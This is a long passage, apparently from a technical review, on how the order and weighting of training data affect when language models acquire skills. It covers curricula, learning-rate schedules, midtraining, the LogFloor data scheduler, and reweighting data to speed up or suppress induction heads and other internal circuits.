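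Teaching a model a new rule can temporarily reduce its accuracy on rules it already knows. This happened in a version of the task with two rules and 10% of the numbers hidden. Accuracy on the first rule fell when the second was introduced, then recovered as training on both continued. The model ended above 98%, whereas training on both rules from the start had failed. Teaching both rules on complete sequences before hiding any numbers worked equally well. With this curriculum, accuracy dropped when numbers were first hidden, but returned to 98% within 40 passes through the data. A developer who tested the model just after either change could wrongly conclude that it had permanently lost the skill.

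The amount of data for each rule matters as well as the order. In one experiment, a model learned a rule from 30% of that rule's possible sequences, but failed to learn it when the researchers added 5% of the sequences for another rule. However, a large amount of data from a second rule sometimes helped a model learn a first rule that it couldn't learn alone. A small amount of data for a new task may therefore be worse than none or a lot, which is a reason to be careful about introducing tasks very gradually.

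In these experiments, order affects what the model learns as well as when it learns it. Joint training leads the model to memorise sequences, while the curriculum leads it to apply the rules. In the biography experiments, by contrast, the model gets past the plateau under any of the orders given enough time, and the schedule mainly helps it do so sooner.

### What these tasks share and what ordinary text lacks

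In all these tasks, many examples depend on the same part of the solution, such as attending to a name or looking up a single step. Some examples make that part easier to learn, and the researchers can identify those examples in advance. The successful curricula for facts, questions and number rules also kept the early material in the data, so the model could build on it without forgetting it.

For most skills a language model learns from ordinary text, nobody knows which part holds up learning or which documents would teach that part. A developer can sort text by length or word rarity, but a short document with common words won't necessarily teach the part of a harder skill that the model is missing. The model also learns many skills at once, so a subset of data that shortens the plateau for one skill may leave out examples that another needs.

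Ordinary text also has some of the helpful structure already. Famous people appear far more often than obscure ones, and simple statements appear alongside complicated arguments. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined checkpoints of OLMo and found that a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether the model could recall it, and that the model learned many common facts early. A schedule that begins with a few frequently mentioned people should help less if the usual data is already uneven. Part of the gain in the biography experiments came from comparing against an equal distribution, which natural text doesn't have.

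Facts in ordinary text also don't share one clear plateau. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked individual facts during pretraining and found that models learned some in the first 20,000 steps, then kept learning and forgetting facts throughout the run. The share of newly learned facts was highest in the last 20,000 steps. Because the plateau doesn't end at the same point for all facts, it is hard to say when a developer should change the data.

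Even on artificial reasoning tasks, order may matter less once a model has had general training. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) trained pretrained language models further on multi-step deductive problems, through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With the same training budget, ordering the problems from easy to hard had no consistent advantage over a random order. The paper suggests that the models may rely on surface patterns rather than logical rules. Alternatively, they may already have learned the individual steps during pretraining, and so had little to learn from easy problems.

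In their work on sparse attention, Zucchet and colleagues propose starting with less varied data and adding variety later as a more general strategy, but they say it needs testing at larger scale and on more realistic data. Some evidence comes from pretraining on real text, where *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that Pythia models went through the same sequence of phases whether the data was in random order or followed one of three curricula based on linguistic difficulty.

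## Ordering data when training language models

Developers can choose the order of ordinary text even without knowing which documents teach which skill. They can sort the text by difficulty or quality, reserve the best text for a chosen stage of training, or test the model as it trains and give it more data for whichever skill is furthest behind. Each of these methods can improve a model or reduce the amount of data it needs. It is less clear whether they change when particular skills appear, because most of the experiments measured only the finished model's performance.

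### A common order of skills

Language models seem to gain simple skills in a similar order even when nobody has arranged their data to produce one. Liu and colleagues call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis. They wrote 91 tests, of which 53 cover simple tasks, such as copying a string or turning "run" into "running", and 38 combine simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first passed 80% accuracy on each task.

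The models learned early to copy and, in easy cases, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They next learned to change letters to upper or lower case, then to change the forms of words, then to translate them. They learned multi-step arithmetic and the harder combinations last.

The researchers compared each pair of models by ranking the tasks by onset in each model and correlating the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average across 45 pairs was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. The paper describes only nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but its table of correlations includes a tenth, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Leaving that model out raises the average only slightly, to 0.82.

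Using a fixed threshold matters much more. With a threshold relative to each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. The researchers suggest that a weak model can reach half of its best score early without being able to do the task usefully. That is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold, but with one, tasks that a model never learned all tied for last place. The high correlations may therefore partly reflect that the same tasks were too hard for different models.

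In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In another 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three it appeared before both. Ties counted in favour of the hypothesis, and there could be many ties because the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart.

The researchers could also estimate how accuracy on a combined task had risen during training without testing that task at each checkpoint. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity at the last token before a correct answer. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves, so the researchers could estimate a missing curve from those of the other tasks. For 26 combined tasks, these estimates explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. They were much less accurate when based on simple tasks alone. The method needs a model that can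 already do the task, so it can't forecast a skill that the model hasn't shown yet.

These results don't show that the order is fixed, because all of the models trained on large, broad collections of text, in which repeated strings are very common and word-for-word translations are rare. Copying would probably come before translation in any of these models, even if translation didn't depend on it. Two of the models had quite different mixtures, one oriented towards natural language and the other towards code, and the correlation between their orders was 0.87. But nobody designed either mixture to change the order. A proper test would be to withhold the data for an early skill, or supply plenty of data for a late one at the start, and see whether the order changed. Parts of the order might stay the same, since a model can hardly write "RUNNING" without being able to form "running". For pairs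 of skills that don't share parts, the order may just reflect how common each skill is in ordinary text.

### Sorting text by difficulty

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. Every run used the same passages, either in random order or sorted by the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. The sorted runs started with low-scoring passages, which were easier for the models to predict. But a teacher might not have started with them, because they included a lot of code and structured data, and the word-frequency curriculum began with text full of rare words.

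The sequence of training phases was the same under every ordering. To identify these phases in the smallest models, the researchers took 14 statistics of each checkpoint's parameters, such as their overall size, and fitted a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. The ordering changed only how long a model spent in each state. This is weak evidence about the order in which models learn skills, because the states are a coarse description of training, and two models could pass through the same five while learning their skills in different orders.

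The curricula did make training more stable in small models. When models with up to 160 million parameters were trained in random order, a few directions came to dominate the layer that produces predictions late in training, and the loss began to rise again. The curricula largely prevented this. They made little difference at 410 million parameters, and a comparison at a billion parameters showed no sign of a lasting advantage.

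Order also affected some specific skills. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, although the 410-million-parameter model gained nothing. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" by about 14 points. Reversing the verb-variety order in a small model removed much of its advantage, so the direction of sorting matters. It is less clear why order mattered, because sorting by word frequency also put code from GitHub early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. The effect may come from the sources rather than the words.

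*Beyond Random Sampling* (2026) reports better results for curricula. Models trained on text sorted by difficulty matched the performance of ordinary training in 18% to 45% fewer steps. Starting with a curriculum and then switching to random order gave lasting improvements of up to 3.5%. The most useful measures of difficulty were how well the text compresses, how varied its vocabulary is and how easy it is to read. Elgaar and Amiri point out that the study's main runs lasted only 10 or 20 billion tokens. The two results are compatible if sorting speeds up early training but most of the benefit disappears in long runs of larger models.

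### Why the same data counts for more at some times

The effect of a passage on the finished model depends on when the model sees it during training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured this by running finished models on their training batches again, in the original order. The training re-evaluation curve plots the finished model's loss on each batch against when the model first saw it. The curve usually has a dip, often somewhat before the end of training. The batches were random samples of the same text, so the dip means that the model retained the batches it saw around that time better than the others.

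Early batches do badly because later training overwrites what the model learned from them. Very late batches can do badly because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes the updates small. A formula for AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models, combines the two effects. AdamW shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. In a run of T steps, the update from step i has this weight in the final parameters:

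cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The first part is the size of the update, and the rest is the fraction that survives all the later shrinking.

Suppose the learning rate stays at its peak for 70% of the run and then drops to 1% of the peak. Suppose also that, at the peak rate, weight decay removes about 63% of an old update over a fifth of the run. The formula then gives these weights, relative to a new update at the peak rate:

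| When the model sees the data | Weight in the final model |
|---|---|
| 20% of the way through | 8% |
| 50% | 36% |
| Just before the drop at 70% | 99% |
| Any time after the drop | about 1% |

Bergsma and colleagues tested a schedule with the same drop. They trained ten models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each and put 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The best place for it was before the drop, where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. Someone choosing by the ordinary training loss would have put it after the drop, where that loss fell fastest. The lowest part of the curve was also the best place under two other schedules, in which the learning rate fell linearly.

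Early data has even less effect than the formula implies, because an update that helped when it was made may not help after the parameters have changed. The researchers therefore predict the shape of the curve as 1 − √c × tᵐ, where c is the weight from the formula, t is the fraction of training completed and m is an adjustable exponent. They used models with 111 million parameters to work out how to set m. For models of up to 3.3 billion parameters, the predicted and measured curves had a correlation of about 0.98. Before starting an expensive run, a developer can therefore estimate when in training good data will have the most effect.

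The curves may also explain a puzzling result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Training on mathematical word problems at the very end helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's learning rate fell to zero over the last 40 million tokens, which at its batch size was only about three steps. (It may also have had less to gain from the problems.)

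In a further test, they took a 3.9-billion-parameter model already trained on 900 billion tokens and trained it on 18 billion more. At all three learning rates they tried, putting 1.3 billion tokens of maths-rich text halfway through this extra training worked better than putting them at the end. At the highest rate, though, even the halfway placement left the model worse than before the extra training.

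A re-evaluation curve shows which part of training leaves the strongest trace in the finished model, but not when a skill appears. A model could gain a skill from early data and later lose it. It could also keep a circuit it built early but forget the text it learned the circuit from, as happened in the biography experiments.

### How a falling learning rate undoes a curriculum

Many curricula for language models sort text by quality rather than difficulty, so that the best text comes last and the model has less time to forget it. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that this order conflicts with the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during training. A lower learning rate reduces the random noise in the updates, but it also reduces how much the model learns from its best data.

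Researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, either in random order or sorted from the lowest quality score to the highest. With a constant learning rate, training on the sorted text gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality text. This advantage shrank when the learning rate fell during training, and it shrank more when the rate fell for longer or to a lower value.

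A constant learning rate leaves more noise in the parameters. The researchers averaged the parameters of the last six checkpoints to reduce this noise. The table gives average scores on eight standard tests.

| Order of the text | Learning rate | Checkpoints averaged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Falls near the end | No | 50.56% |
| Worst to best | Falls near the end | No | 50.34% |
| Random | Constant | Yes | 49.94% |
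| Worst to best | Constant | Yes | 50.95% |

Sorting the text helped only with the constant learning rate, and neither sorting nor averaging alone beat the usual method. Combining both with a learning rate that fell only to about a third of its peak worked best, raising the average score by 1.64 percentage points over random order with the usual decay. That gain is useful to a developer who has no more good data, but it is too small to count as a capability transition.

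Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated curricula because they kept learning-rate schedules suited to randomly ordered text. Elgaar and Amiri's experiments may have the same problem, since they used Pythia's original settings, under which the learning rate falls during training. At least one later project has adopted the averaging method. For *Puro-2B* (2026), a small model trained on a tight budget, a university laboratory sorted the data within each source, resumed training from a late checkpoint at a fixed learning rate and averaged six checkpoints.

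### When specialised data should enter

Developers rarely sort a whole corpus, but many now add a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining, that uses a larger share of mathematics, code or other selected text. They must decide when to start it and how much general text to keep.

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) trained Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, adding specialised data partway through (midtraining). They then fine-tuned the models on small datasets. In the largest model, a midtraining mixture with 20% code reduced the loss on Python code, measured after fine-tuning, from 2.17 to 1.89. Midtraining on mathematics, instructions or better web text made no difference to the code results, so the benefit depends on a close match between the data and the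 skill.

Introducing code early worked better than switching to it later. Models that trained on 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards did better on code than models that switched entirely to code at 83 billion, and they also remembered general text better. They did so with about 23 billion tokens of code, compared with about 45 billion for the late switch. This comparison changed the share of code as well as the timing. When the researchers varied both, a high share of code worked well if it started early, but a lower share worked better after a late start, so raising the share couldn't make up for starting late.

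Liu, Neubig and Xiong suggest that models have a "plasticity window" during which their internal representations are still easy to change. This would be a broader version of the critical windows that researchers have found for single circuits. But the learning rate in their experiments was already falling along a cosine curve. If it fell to zero by the end, it would have been at about 98% of its peak at 12.6 billion tokens and about 28% at 83 billion. The learning-rate schedule, rather than the model itself, might therefore explain part of the window.

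*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) gives good reason to take that possibility seriously. In more than 250 runs, the researchers varied the data schedule and the learning rate separately. Their main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. They trained it on 21 billion more tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematical text. If that share is 10%, for example, the model can train on mathematics alone for the last tenth of the extra training, or on half mathematics and half web text for the last fifth.

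When the learning rate fell throughout the extra training, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics. When the learning rate stayed constant, saving all the mathematics for the end and training on it alone worked best. The amount of mathematics and the total amount of training were the same in both cases.

The learning rate summed over all the mathematical data explains much of this. The table gives that sum, with the peak rate and the length of the extra training each set to 1.

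| Where the mathematics goes | Total with a constant rate | Total with a rate that falls steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics alone for the last 10% | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Half mathematics for the last 20% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 10% mathematics throughout | 0.10 | 0.050 |

With a constant learning rate, every arrangement gives the same total. The late arrangement then does best in the researchers' mathematical model, because noise builds up in the parameters that matter only for mathematics, and training on mathematics removes more of that noise if it comes last. With a falling learning rate, the late arrangement's total is only a tenth of the even arrangement's, which can outweigh this benefit. If the rate falls steeply enough, and under some further assumptions, the best schedule in the model starts with general text, then mixes in a rising share of mathematics, and ends with mathematics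 alone.

A developer can get most of both benefits by keeping the learning rate high when the mathematics starts and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the length of this decay, the best decay took up between 10% and 40% of the period that included specialised data. For the 630-million-parameter model with a fixed share of mathematics, it took up 40%. If the last tenth of the extra training is all mathematics, a 40% decay covers only the last 4% of the extra training.

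*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes similar results for another small model, whose developers raised the share of selected data for the last 10% of training. This gave their best score when the learning rate had been constant until then, but slightly lowered the score when the learning rate had been falling along a cosine curve.

Comparisons of timing can also mislead because later checkpoints have had more training. *PRISM* (2026) applied the same midtraining recipe at three points in the training of a 3-billion-parameter model. The gains in mathematics, code and science were largest when midtraining came last, after the model had learned to handle long inputs. As the researchers acknowledge, the model may simply have been better by that point.

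### Training on whichever skill is furthest behind

These studies judged a schedule by the final model. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* comes closer to controlling onset, because it measures how soon a model reaches a set level on several skills at once. Its method, LogFloor, trains the model in short rounds and tests every skill after each round. A skill's score is its starting loss divided by its current loss, so a score of 3 means the loss has fallen to a third of its starting value. Training stops when every skill has reached a target score, called its floor.

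The next round gives more data to the skills that are furthest below their floors. If dₖ is the shortfall for skill k, or zero if the skill has reached its floor, the skill's share of the data is

wₖ = qₖ exp(dₖ/h) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(dⱼ/h)

The sum runs over all the skills, qₖ is a fixed starting share, and h controls how strongly the method favours the weakest skill. Suppose three skills have equal starting shares and a floor of 3, their scores are 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, and h is 0.5. They then receive 9%, 24% and 67% of the next round. LogFloor also limits how large or small a share can be, and blends the new shares with the previous round's so they change gradually.

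The researchers first tried this with a pretrained model of 1.5 billion parameters and five skills from bAbI, a set of simple artificial reading-comprehension tasks. Over 30 runs, LogFloor needed 56.2% fewer tokens in total than training with equal shares, and an average of 40.5% fewer per run. Some reduction is almost guaranteed, because a run continues until the slowest skill reaches its floor, and with equal shares the skills that have already reached theirs keep getting as much data as before.

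More surprisingly, a small model's schedule also worked for a much larger one. The researchers recorded the shares that LogFloor set for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They then trained the 12-billion-parameter Pythia with equal shares for three rounds, used its scores to find the matching point in the small model's training, and followed the recorded schedule from there without further adjustment. All eight runs reached every floor, with 39.4% fewer tokens in total, or 37.6% fewer after counting the small model's training. This matched the reduction from running LogFloor directly on the large model.

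The size of the benefit is very uncertain because there were only eight runs. The average saving per run was 30.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 50.9%. The small model also has to be able to learn the skills, and thresholds in the data mixture can prevent this.

To test whether the order mattered, the researchers used questions from five subject areas of the MMLU exam and a schedule from a single 70-million-parameter run. In a 12-billion-parameter model, following the schedule saved 60.3% of the training rounds. Keeping each subject at its average share of the data throughout saved 10.3%, and running the schedule in reverse saved 6.0%. On the bAbI skills, average shares kept more of the benefit, saving 20.1% of the tokens compared with 35.1% for the original order, while the reversed schedule missed at least one floor in two of eight runs.

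These are good controls because the reversed schedule contains the same shares. But they don't show that learning one skill prepares the model for the next, as learning short chains of lookups prepares it for long ones. LogFloor treats the skills as separate, and reversing its schedule gives skills data when they need it least. The order may matter only because the same skills tend to fall behind at the same stage in both models.

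The experiments also differ from pretraining, because the researchers further trained existing models on narrow tasks with much less data. The eight comparison runs at 12 billion parameters used about 100,000 tokens each, whereas Pythia's pretraining used 300 billion. With so little data, LogFloor may mostly be eliciting and improving abilities the models had already gained in pretraining. Its savings were weak when the researchers started from the earliest pretraining checkpoints, and became consistent only from step 16,000.

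## Reweighting data to speed up or suppress a chosen circuit

Methods like LogFloor choose data by testing what a model can do. If researchers know which circuit produces a skill, they can instead choose data for its effect on that circuit. In small language models, this has made induction heads form earlier, later or not at all. In one artificial task, it changed which of two rules a network learned. The same extra data can speed up a circuit at one point in training and slow it down at another.

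### How part of a network responds to data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimate how a number that describes part of a trained network would change if one token counted for slightly more in training. They call this change a susceptibility.

Retraining the model for every token would be far too expensive, so they use random variations of a single trained model. They take gradient steps with added noise, which produces many nearby versions of the model that fit the training data almost as well. Suppose the number tends to be high in the versions that predict a certain token well. Giving that token more weight favours those versions, so the average of the number rises. The susceptibility is therefore a covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together:

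χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

φ is the number that describes the network, ℓ is the loss on the token, and L is the average loss on all the training data. Suppose that in half of the versions φ is 2 and the token's loss is 0.5 below L, while in the other half φ is 1 and the token's loss is 0.5 above L. The covariance is −0.25, so χ is 0.25, and more weight on the token would raise φ.

For an attention head, φ measures how much the overall loss rises when the head's parameters vary and everything else stays fixed. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) explain how to interpret the sign of a susceptibility in *Embryology of a Language Model*. When it is negative, changes to the head that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, which suggests that the head helps to predict that token. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the token less likely, for example by favouring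 a different continuation.

### From a desired change to new data weights

Patterning collects the susceptibilities in a matrix, also written χ, with a row for each measurement of the network and a column for each piece or kind of data. If dh is a list of small changes to the data weights and dμ is the list of resulting changes in the measurements, then, apart from a constant factor,

dμ = χ dh

A developer who wants a particular dμ has to solve this equation in reverse:

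dh = χ†dμ

χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. There are usually far more pieces of data than measurements, so many different reweightings would give the desired change. The pseudo-inverse picks the smallest, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squared weight changes.

With two measurements and two kinds of data, χ† is normally just the ordinary inverse. Suppose that a developer can reweight code and news, and that two circuits respond like this:

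| | Code | News |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Circuit B | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The developer wants to raise the measurement for A by 0.12 without changing B. Giving code 20% more weight would raise A by that much but also raise B by 0.06. The inverse of the matrix has the rows (2.08, −0.83) and (−1.25, 2.50). Multiplying it by the target (0.12, 0) gives (0.25, −0.15), which means 25% more weight on code and 15% less on news. A then rises by 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.12, and the two effects on B cancel out.

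This works badly if both kinds of data have nearly the same effects. If the rows were (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.45), the same target would require 270% more weight on code and 300% less on news, which is impossible without negative weights. Small errors in the estimates would also change the required weights a lot.

### Changing the weight of repeated patterns

Wang and Murfet tested the method on the two-layer, 3-million-parameter model in which Hoogland and colleagues had tracked the induction circuit. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each of the model's attention heads. The main pattern of variation in these numbers accounted for about 96% of the variance and mostly reflected whether the model as a whole promoted or suppressed a token. The second pattern accounted for only about 2%, but it separated tokens that complete a repeated pair from other tokens, and induction heads from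 other heads.

Because the researchers targeted only this second pattern, they could solve the equation simply by weighting each token according to its score on the pattern. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each weight. Tokens with weaker scores got intermediate weights, and the rest kept a weight of 1.

With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and gave them higher prefix-matching scores. Models trained with the normal weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. The previous-token heads, the other half of the circuit, changed similarly.

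The intervention also had side effects. With a weight of 0, the heads responded differently to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. Among the models compared, one per weight, the model trained with normal weights had the lowest loss on ordinary text, so even the changes that strengthened the circuit made the model slightly worse overall.

A simple rule can suppress the circuit too. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens and ignored the loss on every token that completed a pair already seen in the same context, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens. Only one of the 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in an ordinary model, and it developed gradually, over about 1,800 steps.

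To check whether learning from fewer tokens explained this result, they also trained a model that ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, that model could continue a repeated random sequence with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model that ignored repeated pairs. This is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters, in a model more than 300 times as large as the one Wang and Murfet used. The main comparison used one random seed, although two further seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

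Suppressing the circuit barely affected some related skills. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks in which the model has to produce something new from a few examples, such as giving Cairo for Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. The model with suppressed induction heads averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. It did better than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%, when copying couldn't help because none of the examples had the same answer as the question. Both models gained these skills at about the same time.

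*Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimated each training example's influence to find the data that most promoted induction heads in Pythia models. Much of it was repetitive, structured text such as LaTeX and XML. Removing or adding a small share of these examples changed when the heads emerged, while doing the same with random examples had no effect. The paper also reports that changing when the heads form changes a model's in-context learning, which is compatible with the earlier finding if the effect is mainly on copying.

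A developer may not need χ for induction heads, because matching repeated pairs takes much less compute and finds many of the same tokens. Patterning would be more useful for a circuit whose training data nobody can describe with a simple rule.

### Why reweighting moved the onset when natural repetition didn't

In the experiment by Aoyama and colleagues, more natural repetition made induction heads develop more steeply, but the trend towards earlier onset was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the reweighting results, which showed a clearer effect.

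The size of the change is one likely reason for the difference. Heads failed to form when 30% of passages had a repeated pair, and the share can't exceed 100%, so the useful range is only about threefold. The share also counts a passage with one repeated pair the same as a passage with twenty. A weight of 4 quadruples the learning signal from every selected token without changing the text.

The selected tokens are also more useful for learning induction. Many repeated pairs in ordinary text are common phrases, which a model can learn to complete from memory. The tokens Wang and Murfet weighted most heavily included second and later appearances of rare biological terms, which a model can't easily predict without looking back at the earlier text.

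Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured onset. Aoyama and colleagues used the point where the prefix-matching score starts to rise, while Wang and Murfet compared whole curves. If two curves leave the baseline at the same step but one rises more steeply, the steeper one reaches any given score sooner, so its heads seem to form earlier. Some of the acceleration could be this steeper rise, which Aoyama and colleagues call slanting. Testing both changes on one model with one measure of onset would settle this.

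### Critical windows

Lee and colleagues found that putting extra weight on repeated patterns works best as the induction circuit starts to form. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps and, during a single 500-step window, quadrupled the loss on tokens that complete a repeated pair. Every run started from the same parameters and used the same data in the same order.

| Window with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
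|---|---|
| None | Form at about step 7,000 |
| Starting at step 0 or 1,000 | Form later, or fail to form stably |
| Starting at step 2,000 | Form at about the usual time |
| Starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 | Form sooner, from about step 5,000 |

A critical window is a period in which a given kind of data has an unusually large effect on circuit formation. Here the window opened a few thousand steps before the heads would have formed anyway. A developer could make the heads form up to 2,000 steps earlier by reweighting the data for only 500 steps in this window. But the experiment used only one random seed, so the window's exact boundaries could easily differ in another run.

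Lee and colleagues could see the window in the model trained without extra weight. They used a quantity closely related to susceptibility to estimate whether learning from one induction token helped or hindered learning from another. Early in training, induction tokens helped each other little or interfered. The estimated effect became more positive slowly for about 2,000 steps, then much faster. Extra weight applied during this faster period sped up the formation of the induction heads.

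Their theory predicts such changes. While a Bayesian learner is switching between two solutions, it gives both substantial probability. Examples that the two solutions handle differently then have extra influence on each other, proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability of one solution. This factor is 0.25 when the solutions are equally likely and 0.09 when one has 90% probability, so influence can peak during the switch.

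Influence can also change sign during training. In a small network that learned facts about animals and plants, data about dogs at first helped it learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the same data hindered its learning about sparrows. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, training on opening or closing brackets helped the model learn the other kind very early in training, but soon began to interfere.

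A weight of 4 in the first 500 steps delayed the heads, yet Wang and Murfet found that a weight of 4 throughout training made them form earlier. Perhaps the extra weight helps more during the critical window than it hurts beforehand. If so, introducing it at the start of the window should work better than using it throughout. The results could also differ because the two experiments selected tokens differently, or because removing the extra weight abruptly after 500 steps disrupted learning. Wang and Murfet suggest adjusting the weights during training, but so far they have only set them in advance.

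### Delaying a grammatical structure

In an earlier experiment, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*) tested timing by changing the loss instead of the data. They trained BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads learn to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, which the researchers call syntactic attention structure. In ordinary training, this structure appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and accuracy on grammar tests began to rise soon afterwards.

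To control the structure, they added a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

Here λ is a number the researchers chose, not the local learning coefficient. A positive λ penalises the structure, and a negative one rewards it. The table gives results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three random seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and BLiMP tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

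| Treatment of the structure | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising the structure throughout training prevented the sudden gain in grammar, which is strong evidence that the gain depends on the structure. Rewarding it throughout training helped at first but later made the model much worse and didn't improve its final grammar score. Strengthening an internal structure therefore doesn't necessarily improve the skill that depends on it.

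A brief penalty at the start made the structure appear sooner and more strongly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns at around step 6,000 if the structure is suppressed. Briefly delaying the structure may let the model learn useful patterns first. The gain was small and disappeared with longer training. They also chose the penalty's length, 3,000 steps, because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried.

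Longer suppression instead delayed and weakened the structure. If it lasted until the model had adopted the other strategy, the structure never showed its usual sharp rise. Removing the penalty while the model was adopting that strategy gave worse results on every measure than removing it earlier or later. The learning rate was still rising during the first 10,000 steps, so the size of the updates also differed depending on when the penalty was removed, which may explain part of the effect.

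As in the results of Lee and colleagues, encouraging a structure from the start was not the best way to get it. But missing the window had more lasting consequences for BERT. A developer who delays a structure for too long may prevent it altogether, and may lose other abilities that depend on it.

### Choosing between two rules

Wang and Murfet also used patterning to influence which solution a model learns. They trained transformers to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 round brackets is correctly nested. A correct sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and never closes a bracket before opening it. The training data left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((", so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts.

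The omitted sequences are all incorrect, so they show which rule a model has learned. A model that checks the nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while a model that counts accepts them and scores close to 0. Training on the original data produced both kinds of model, depending on the random seed and the order of the data, and the average score was 0.310.

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the free-energy formula favours the simpler one, which has the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would make one rule more complex without affecting the other. From 30 trained models, they took the three that most clearly checked the nesting and the three that most clearly counted, and compared the susceptibilities of 1,024 training examples between the two groups. Here χ has one row for each rule. If the two rows are about the same size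 and uncorrelated, the solution to the patterning equation is to weight each example by the difference between its two susceptibilities.

Two types of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and the researchers expected them to make the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra brackets of one kind, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for much of their length. The researchers expected these to make the counting rule more complex. Both rules reject both types, so you can't tell from the labels alone which rule the extra examples favour.

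They replaced some of the incorrect sequences in the training data with one type or the other and trained 100 new models on each version.

| Training data | Measured change in complexity | Average score on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Nesting rule more complex, counting rule about the same | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Both rules simpler, especially the nesting rule | 0.497 |

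With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to count, and the complexity of the two rules changed as predicted. With more "almost equal" sequences, more models learned to check the nesting, but for a different reason than predicted. Both rules became simpler, the nesting rule more so, although the researchers had meant to make counting more complex.

That second result is useful to a developer but weakens the case for the theory. The effect went in the predicted direction but not for the predicted reason, and with only two possible directions, the match could be luck. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for an approximation that assumes small changes. They had replaced about two-thirds of the incorrect sequences, compared with a little over a third in the other version. The effect on the models was also weaker, perhaps because "almost equal" sequences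 were already about seven times as common in random data.

Still, reweighting the data changed the output of 100 training runs from a mixture of two rules to a single rule, which is far more control than any of the curricula for ordinary text achieved. This was possible because the researchers knew both rules and already had models that followed each one.

### Larger models, larger changes and cost

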